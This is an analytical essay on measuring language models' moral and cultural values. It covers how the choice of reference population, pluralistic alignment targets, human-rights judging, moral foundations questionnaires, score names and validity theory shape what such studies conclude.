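Comparing the model with humanity as a whole still involves a choice. In an invented example, 70 per cent of country A's 300 million people approve of some practice, and 20 per cent of country B's 1,400 million people do. A model approves in 40 per cent of its replies.

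counting each country equally: (70 + 20) / 2 = 45 per cent

counting each person equally: (300 × 70 + 1,400 × 20) / 1,700 = 28.8 per cent

The model is 5 points below the first average and 11.2 points above the second, so the same data could support a headline that the model is stricter than the world or that it is more permissive.

Pooling everyone who answered the survey gives a third average. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses survey data from about 3,000 Chinese and 2,500 American respondents, although China has about four times as many people as the United States. If B had 3,000 respondents and A had 2,500, the pooled average would be (3,000 × 20 + 2,500 × 70) / 5,500, or 42.7 per cent. These weights depend on how many interviews each survey team carried out, which is not a good moral reason to give a country more influence.

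Counting countries equally also makes the result depend on borders. If B split into two countries with the same opinions, the average would fall from 45 to (70 + 20 + 20) / 3, or 36.7 per cent, and the model would go from below average to above average. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, note a similar problem with giving perspectives equal weight, since splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence. Counting people equally removes the dependence on borders but gives B 82 per cent of the weight.

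### Where a model might be expected to stand

Each possible target gives a different verdict on the same model:

| Target | Approval rate to aim for | Model at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of people | 28.8% | 11.2 points too high |
| Average of countries | 45% | 5 points too low |
| Equal distance from A and B | 45% | 5 points too low |
| Public of country A | 70% | 30 points too low |
| Public of country B | 20% | 20 points too high |

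The moral case for using the world average is that everyone's opinion counts equally, whether or not they live in a rich country. The main difficulty is that popular views can be wrong. Widespread approval doesn't make a practice acceptable if it harms a minority, and the people it harms may be too few to affect the average.

The case for keeping a model equally distant from all countries is that a company offering one chatbot to the whole world arguably shouldn't favour any country's culture. But equal distance may be impossible. If the approval rates in three countries are 20, 50 and 70 per cent, no rate is equally far from all three. Over many questions, a model could achieve equal distance by being equally unlike everyone, which would hardly satisfy people who want it to represent them.

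A model could instead follow the user's own society, aiming for 70 per cent approval with users in A and 20 per cent with users in B. Advice that ignores local expectations can get people into trouble, and communities have some claim to live by their own norms rather than a foreign company's. But one in five people in B approves of the practice, and these people may most need an adviser that doesn't repeat the majority view. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that a model can match the most common human answer and still miss how people weigh cultural norms against their own preferences.

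The public of a single country could set the standard for all users. For example, a company based in country A might follow A's public, whose elected government regulates it. The case for this is democratic accountability, since A's citizens can vote for a government that will change the company's behaviour. But the 1.4 billion people in country B, who can't vote in A, would then get answers that suit A.

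All these proposals can reduce a divided population to one position. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) propose alternatives that preserve disagreement. Their explicit moral premise is that AI systems should reflect and support the diversity of human values. They call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. For country A, it would approve in 70 per cent of replies and disapprove in 30 per cent. This preserves minority views and suits researchers who want to simulate a survey.

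It is much less suitable for someone asking for advice, because the view that person hears depends on chance. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a common view will appear often even if it is harmful, and ask whose distribution a general model such as ChatGPT should match. Matching the overall distribution can also hide large errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size approve of something at rates of 80 and 20 per cent, while the model puts the rates at 20 and 80. The overall rate is 50 per cent in both cases, so the match looks perfect even though the model is off by 60 points for each group.

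*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls distributional pluralism a "descriptive approach". An account of the population's beliefs is descriptive, but the aim of matching those beliefs sets a standard for the model.

Sorensen and colleagues also propose that the model present every reasonable answer in one reply. They call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that a public considers acceptable at a given time. They suggest counting an answer as reasonable if it has a minimum level of public support, perhaps with extra restrictions for safety. With a minimum of 25 per cent, approval of the practice would count as reasonable in A and in the two populations combined, but not in B, so the developer still has to choose a population.

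Their third proposal, steerable pluralism, lets a model adopt a perspective on request. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts cultural alignment and personalisation for individual users in this category. Steerable pluralism postpones the choice of target until someone uses the model, but the developer has to decide which perspectives users may request and what the model does when they request none.

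### Resemblance to the West and human rights

Zhou and colleagues compared five models with WEIRD countries and also tested the models' survey answers against another moral standard, human rights. For the first comparison, they ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched each model's. They also ranked the countries by years of schooling, industrial strength, income per person and political rights, and by whether they are Western.

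The study compared rankings using Kendall's correlation, which, ignoring ties, is the share of country pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For political rights, GPT-3.5 scored 0.42, which means the rankings agreed on the order of about 71 per cent of pairs. BLOOM and Qwen scored 0.30, or about 65 per cent. Even the models that looked least WEIRD therefore tended to resemble democratic countries more than less democratic ones.

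The team then used GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM as judges. The judges checked each answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional documents, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two judges said that it conflicted with an article. These are the percentages of answers that did:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
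| Southeast Asian declaration | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Arab Charter | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 12.3 |
| African Charter | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to violate human rights. That fits a comparison with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration, but Qwen is nearly tied there with GPT-3.5, which the team describes as the most WEIRD model. BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional documents, though the difference is negligible under the African Charter. These mixed results from five models don't establish a general trade-off between cultural variety and human rights.

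The judging also has weaknesses. Two researchers checked 150 answers by hand, consulting an expert where they disagreed, and found the AI judges were right 91 per cent of the time. But if about 14 per cent of answers are violations, a judge that never reported a violation would be right about 86 per cent of the time. Three of the tested models also helped judge their own answers.

Some of the answers counted as violations are factual claims rather than moral views. One survey question asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the respondent's country. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. A person who gives that answer is reporting an abuse, quite possibly because they object to it.

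The rights standard isn't neutral either. The African Charter stresses collective rights, and the Southeast Asian and Arab documents give more weight to state sovereignty and local values. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, it had only 58 members, and most of Africa was still under colonial rule. Even with a text to apply, the two researchers disagreed about whether objecting to drug addicts as neighbours violates rights or is just a personal preference.

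However, a standard can favour some countries' answers over others' and still be right. One survey question is whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. In New Zealand 91 per cent of people said never, but in Tajikistan only 23 per cent did. A model that matched the average of the two countries, weighted equally, would answer "never" 57 per cent of the time and find some justification the other 43 per cent. Most people who want models to be culturally balanced would reject that result, so they must already accept some moral standard besides balance.

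Zhou and colleagues use both kinds of standard. They call a flat line on one graph "ideal", meaning that a model's distance from a country wouldn't depend on how WEIRD the country is. But they also conclude that resembling WEIRD countries may not be harmful, because it often goes with support for equality and democracy. To partly reconcile the two aims, they propose training models on explicit human rights principles. This would give the rights documents more authority than the survey results.

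### When the profile becomes the target

Researchers can also use one person's value profile as a target. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) started with PVQ answers from 959 Americans and selected 152 people with very different priorities. They then tried to make models give advice that reflected each person's profile.

Their method picks out the values that matter for a particular question. For each value v it calculates

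s = u × r

where u is the user's centred score for the value and r is its relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad when her parents want her nearby. Her centred scores are +1.0 for achievement, +0.4 for benevolence and −0.6 for tradition, and the relevance scores are 1, 1 and 0.5. The results are 1.0, 0.4 and −0.3. The prompt therefore tells the model to favour achievement and benevolence and to give tradition less weight. A user with the opposite priorities would get different advice about the same job.

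The researchers tested this on dilemmas from a set of 1,501, sometimes combining the prompt with changes to the model's internal states or with extra training for each value. They used GPT-4o mini to rate the values in each reply, then compared the order of those values with the order in the user's profile. The average rank correlation was 0.131 without personalisation and 0.133 when they gave the model only the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. It was 0.372 with the prompt alone and 0.522 with the prompt and extra training.

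Human readers noticed a smaller change, rating the targeted values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale in replies written with the prompt than in those written without it. The match also remained worst for users who cared most about power and achievement, perhaps because the models' usual concern for others is hard to override.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh contrast their approach with methods that treat certain values as good for everyone, and they call Schwartz's values descriptive. The profile does describe what a person cares about, but the claim that advice should follow the profile is a moral one. The case for that claim is based on autonomy, people's right to run their lives by their own priorities.

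That case is strong for the daughter's career but weaker when the advice affects someone else. A manager who ranks power first might ask how to treat a struggling employee, and the employee's interests matter just as much even if the manager scores low on benevolence. People may also want advice that challenges their priorities. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice built around someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, so a company or campaign could use the same method to manipulate that person.

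### What a researcher can still report

Researchers can best keep their reports descriptive by comparing a model with several reference groups, giving a reason for including each, and making any verdict conditional. In the two-country example, a researcher could report that the model approves 11.2 points too often if every person should count equally, and 5 points too rarely if every country should. Both statements are true whichever weighting is right. A reader who rejects both conditions can use the original figures to calculate the model's distance from another target.

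Researchers choose which groups and conditions to compare, and that choice influences what readers notice. If a study compares a model only with Americans and calls them the "human baseline", American answers will look like the normal human ones. But a researcher can choose what to measure without saying how the model ought to answer. The difference between the model's answers and Egyptians' answers is the same whether or not anyone reports it, and another researcher can add Egypt to the comparison.

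This remedy is limited by the available data, because a group that nobody has surveyed can't serve as a reference group, even if it has a strong claim to be one. Poland, for example, didn't take part in the most recent completed wave of the World Values Survey, so Slovakia had to stand in for it when the Polish model was tested.

Johnson's idea of measurement before prescription still holds in this conditional form, but anyone who calls a model's distance from a reference group a defect needs to state a standard and argue for it. Adding reference groups doesn't remove a standard that comes from the questionnaire itself, because every group has answered the same items.

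## How the questionnaire itself sets a standard

The MFQ includes the statement "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn", and agreeing with it raises the authority score. In 1950 Theodor Adorno and colleagues put a very similar statement in the F-scale, a questionnaire meant to detect people drawn to fascism. A model that agrees with both statements scores higher on moral concern for authority in the MFQ and on authoritarian personality in the F-scale.

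### Whether loyalty, authority and purity are moral

Psychologists once defined morality more narrowly than the MFQ does. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern field, studied how children come to understand justice, and Carol Gilligan added care. Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel then limited the moral domain to judgments of justice, rights and welfare. Haidt and Graham (2007) object in *When Morality Opposes Justice* that this definition favours one side in politics. If morality is only about protecting individuals, conservatives who oppose social justice programmes on other grounds can't have moral reasons, so researchers look to fear or prejudice to explain their opposition.

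Haidt and Graham count a concern as moral if people treat it as moral. They note that loyalty, respect for elders, food and sex feature heavily in the Old Testament, the Koran, Confucius and most descriptions of non-Western societies. They also asked 1,613 people how relevant 15 considerations were to their judgments of right and wrong. These respondents were probably the same online volunteers whom Abdulhai and colleagues later used as a reference group for GPT-3. Extreme liberals rated only harm and fairness as highly relevant, while extreme conservatives rated all five foundations about equally. Graham, Haidt and Nosek found the same pattern in four studies (*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, 2009).

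People also appear to treat these concerns as more than custom. Turiel's theory holds that people see a moral wrong, unlike a breach of convention, as harmful in itself and wrong everywhere. Political orientation and analytic thinking predict which moral values people endorse. *Representations of moral violations* reports three studies in which they also predicted whether people saw violations this way.

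Haidt and Graham ask psychologists to recognise loyalty, authority and purity as moral concerns, even if they don't share them. They don't ask psychologists to praise group favouritism or inequality. The claim that these are moral concerns is descriptive, but Haidt and Graham end the paper by asking liberals to respect these concerns, which also requires a moral premise about tolerance.

Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020) object in *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*. The team includes John Jost, a psychologist who explains conservatism partly by people's need to reduce uncertainty and threat. They say that moral foundations theorists simply assert that the binding foundations are moral, without showing that ethical concern motivates them. In one of their studies, 225 New York University students answered questionnaires about their moral concerns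 and motives, with these correlations:

| | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Need for definite answers | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Anxiety about death | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Belief that the economic system is fair | −0.23 | 0.43 |

They also cite studies linking the binding foundations to authoritarianism, prejudice against other groups and blaming rape victims, while care and fairness show the opposite links. After the London bombings of July 2005, survey respondents endorsed loyalty more and fairness less than respondents had shortly before. When researchers followed the same people over time, political ideology predicted later moral concerns better than the reverse.

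This is good evidence about why people hold these concerns, but weaker evidence that the concerns aren't moral. Empathy is a psychological motive too, so if having such a motive disqualifies loyalty, it also disqualifies care. The team also cites tests of moral reasoning on which people who endorse the binding foundations do worse. But those tests follow Kohlberg, who ranked reasoning about social order below reasoning about justice, so their scoring builds in part of what is in dispute. The link with authoritarianism is also partly built in, because the questionnaires contain such similar statements. The links with prejudice and victim-blaming are more troubling, but they count against the binding foundations only because prejudice and victim-blaming are wrong, which is itself a moral judgment, though one that is easy to defend.

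Haidt and Graham use "moral" for whatever people treat as a matter of right and wrong, while Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues reserve it for concerns that deserve the name. The MFQ can measure what is moral in the first sense without settling what is moral in the second. A high authority score then means that authority counts as relevant to right and wrong in a model's answers, and a researcher who finds this worrying can argue separately that it is a problem.

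### Concerns that are not on the list

*Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) starts from a theory instead of a survey of what people treat as moral issues. The theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, is that moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation. The paper identifies these problems using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. For example, two people who both want a field could fight over it, but they both avoid the harm of fighting if they let whoever had it first keep it. The theory therefore predicts that people will treat respect for property as morally good.

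It has seven domains: family, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. Care and purity aren't among them. Curry and colleagues argue that care is too general to be one domain, because people condemn some harms, such as murder, and approve of others, such as punishment. They think avoiding disease becomes a moral matter only when it affects other people, so eating rotten fruit is merely unwise but coughing over other passengers is wrong.

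The team asked 1,392 British adults how relevant each domain was to right and wrong, from 0 to 100:

| Domain | Average relevance | Place in the MFQ |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 67.0 | No foundation; loyalty to family counts as group loyalty |
| Reciprocity | 66.5 | No items |
| Property | 65.5 | One item about inheritance, under fairness |
| Heroism | 61.8 | No items |
| Group loyalty | 59.8 | Loyalty |
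| Fairness | 56.5 | Fairness |
| Deference | 53.9 | Authority |

The four domains without their own foundation in the MFQ all scored higher than the three with one. But the new questionnaire also leaves out care, which seems to matter to people at least as much as any of the seven domains. Another 1,042 British adults rated the relevance of the MFQ's care items at 4.63 on a scale from 1 to 6, or about 73 out of 100, though the comparison is rough because the samples and scales differed. The same people rated purity at 3.80, or 56 out of 100. Curry and colleagues accept that this appears to contradict their theory.

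They also argue that their list fits the structure of people's answers better. Relevance ratings on their questionnaire formed the seven expected groups, while those on the MFQ formed only three. The comparison favours the new questionnaire, because the team chose its 42 items from 154 using answers from the people who then provided the first test. In a new American sample, the relevance ratings again formed seven groups, but the agreement ratings formed only five. More fundamentally, factor analysis can only sort the items that someone has written, so a questionnaire with several items about family and none about care can produce a family factor but not a care factor.

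The choice of list can also change which group a model resembles. Here are invented scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Care | Loyalty | Purity | Reciprocity | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Group A | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Group B | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

On a questionnaire that covers care, loyalty and purity, the total distance is 0.6 to group A and 2.8 to group B. On one that covers loyalty, reciprocity and property, it is 2.3 to A and 0.6 to B.

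### Liberty and the two kinds of fairness

The list of foundations in moral foundations theory has changed. According to Outside the Beltway's *Why Moral Persuasion is So Hard*, American political disputes from 2009 on were more about liberty and about whether fairness means equality or proportionality. The theory's founders also began to study libertarians. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) surveyed 11,994 libertarians online and found that they valued individual liberty above all and endorsed other moral principles less than liberals and conservatives did. Neither the MFQ nor the MFQ-2 scores liberty, so a libertarian, or a model with similar views, may seem to have few strong moral concerns on either questionnaire.

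The vignettes do cover liberty, so Kirgis could compare models with people on it, while Abdulhai and colleagues, who used the MFQ, could not.

Splitting fairness also revealed that all four models Aksoy tested scored lowest on equality, which a combined fairness score could have hidden. The split changes how much each concern counts toward a total distance. Loyalty, authority and purity make up three of the five scores on the MFQ but three of six on the MFQ-2. Haidt and Graham's claim that justice is half of liberal morality and a fifth of conservative morality also depends on the number of foundations. Counting fairness as two would raise its share of conservative morality to a third without any change in conservatives' views.

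Even when the list of concerns is fixed, the items determine which version of each concern counts. In Econlib's *Haidt Responds* (2010), Haidt suggests that liberals have their own form of purity, found mainly in their attitudes to the environment, and mentions trial items meant to capture it. Seeing the pollution of a river as a desecration doesn't raise someone's score on MFQ items about chastity and God. Similarly, van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues (2024) note in *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict* that items about loyalty to one's country probably get different answers from items about loyalty to one's labour union. If most loyalty items are patriotic, a model that sides with striking workers may score low on loyalty.

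Van Leeuwen and colleagues used the cooperation questionnaire, whose creators tried to keep politics out of the items, to study the link between politics and morality. In samples from the United States, Denmark, the Netherlands and Reddit, conservatism was consistently associated with deference. The data didn't support most of their other predictions, largely because of problems with the political scales, so the study can't show how much of the usual pattern comes from the MFQ's wording.

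### Names that praise or blame

A score's name can also imply approval. In Welzel's index of emancipative values, "emancipative" describes the high-scoring answers fairly well, since they favour freedom from outside control. But emancipation also means release from unjust control, as when slaves gain their freedom. Philosophers call such words "thick" because they both describe and evaluate, as "cruel" and "brave" do.

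Suppose someone says abortion is never justifiable because they believe it kills a child. Abortion is one of the index's twelve questions, so this answer lowers their score by up to a twelfth of the scale compared with saying it is always justifiable. The score correctly shows that they give less weight to personal choice here. But calling them less emancipated suggests they haven't yet escaped something, which their answer doesn't show.

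A critic could call the same index "permissiveness", but that name is biased in the opposite direction and doesn't describe the questions on gender equality very well. "Support for personal choice and equality" is longer but covers everything the questions measure. It also lets readers decide for themselves whether it is good for a model to score higher than Egyptians.

Researchers in the moral foundations dispute also use competing names for the same values. Moral foundations theorists call care and fairness "individualizing", while Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues label the pair "humanizing concerns" in their results, which makes a low score sound inhumane. Zheng and colleagues named two of their three human viewpoints "Empathic Protection" and "Civic Decency". A model that doesn't match the "Civic Decency" viewpoint can seem to lack decency, even though the rankings of only eight people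 defined it.

### What makes a test valid

Whether these problems make a questionnaire invalid depends on what validity means. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of test scores and the actions based on them. On this view, a researcher has to examine the values implied by a construct's name and the consequences of using the test.

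Suppose a school system buys only chatbots with high purity scores, and companies respond by training their models to praise chastity. Messick would want a validation study to consider this result, although he didn't think every bad consequence makes a test invalid. He was mainly concerned with harm caused by a flaw in the measurement, such as missing content. For example, the school system might reject a chatbot because the purity items cover religion but not nature.

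Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden define validity much more simply in *The concept of validity* (2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and a higher temperature makes the liquid rise, even if someone uses the reading to make a bad decision. The consequences still matter when deciding whether to use a test, but they don't affect whether it measures the attribute.

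McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, points out that a measure can fail because the attribute doesn't exist, or because it exists but doesn't cause the scores. For example, a language model may have no general concern for loyalty, or it may have one while a preference for high numbers produces most of the differences in its scores.

The simpler definition is better for deciding whether a profile describes a model, because answers that come from a preference for high numbers don't measure a moral concern, even if using the scores has good consequences. But researchers can't use it to decide which attributes are worth measuring or what to call them. It is also hard to apply to Welzel's index. If the index is a sum of separate parts, as Welzel says, no single attribute causes all the answers.

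In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova considers measures whose definitions contain value judgments. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an empirical claim, but testing it requires a view about what makes a life go well. Alexandrova calls such claims mixed. Removing the value judgment would often change what the claim is about, so she advises scientists to state it openly, check whether it is controversial and consult the people it affects.

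The claim that a model agrees with statements about obeying parents isn't mixed in this sense, even though someone chose the statements. But the claim that a model has a broader morality than liberals do is mixed if "broader" implies better, or if "morality" means only concerns that deserve to be called moral.

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas into computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that computer systems often measure things nobody can observe directly, such as a person's risk of committing a crime, and can cause harm when the measure doesn't match the construct. One of their examples is a healthcare system that estimated patients' medical need from the cost of their past care. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because hospitals had spent less on them. Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to define the construct first and then defend the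 link between it and the data. They include Messick's concern with consequences and point out that people may disagree about the construct itself. Fairness is their main example, and the MFQ-2's split between equality and proportionality shows the same disagreement.

### Human psychology as the pattern to match

Comparing a model's scores with people's requires measurement invariance, so researchers have good reason to look for the human structure in models' answers. Its absence is a reason not to compare the scores, but it doesn't show that the model ought to have that structure.

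People's scores for authority and purity may rise together partly because many religions teach both. But a model could consistently respect legitimate authority without caring about chastity. Zheng and colleagues say the structure they found among people is a reference for one questionnaire and one sample, not a universal morality. Yet they measure "alignment" with it and call departures "misalignment". Their 35 participants lived in 22 countries, which is a reasonable spread for finding a few shared viewpoints, but it doesn't make those viewpoints a standard for models.

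Behavioural checks require judgments too. In Jung and colleagues' advice task, someone had to decide that keeping quiet about the boss's event upheld authority. Another reader might say that a good subordinate warns the boss about the resentment the event will cause. The models' advice differed so little that relabelling a few dilemmas could change the models' ranking. Researchers could ask people with different moral and political views to label the advice, then report whether the ranking holds under each set of labels.

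Johnson goes further and argues that instruments partly create what they measure. This is true of a profile's categories, since no model has an MFQ purity score until someone writes purity items and decides how to combine the answers. But the researcher doesn't choose the model's answers. If a model rejects a statement about chastity under every reasonable wording, that is a fact about the model, even if someone thinks the statement belongs in a questionnaire about religion.

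### Judgments that are not verdicts

A researcher has to decide which concerns to cover, what each one means, which items represent it, what to call the score and which behaviour should follow from it. Moral views can influence all these decisions, but the decisions don't imply that a model should score high or low. Jost and Haidt could agree that a model scores 4.2 on authority and still disagree about whether to change the model.

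The difference is easy to miss when a questionnaire has no answer key. Didenko and colleagues treat both options in each of their scenarios as legitimate, which is a moral judgment that some respondents would reject. They then present their benchmark as a way to detect "normative biases" that depart from what a society expects. Calling these departures biases also assumes a standard, that a model should follow local expectations.

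Researchers can make their judgments easier to inspect by publishing the questionnaire items beside each score and saying which concerns they didn't measure. They can also repeat a study with a questionnaire based on a different theory, as the PNAS study of 48 countries did. Studies of models' default profiles could use the same check.
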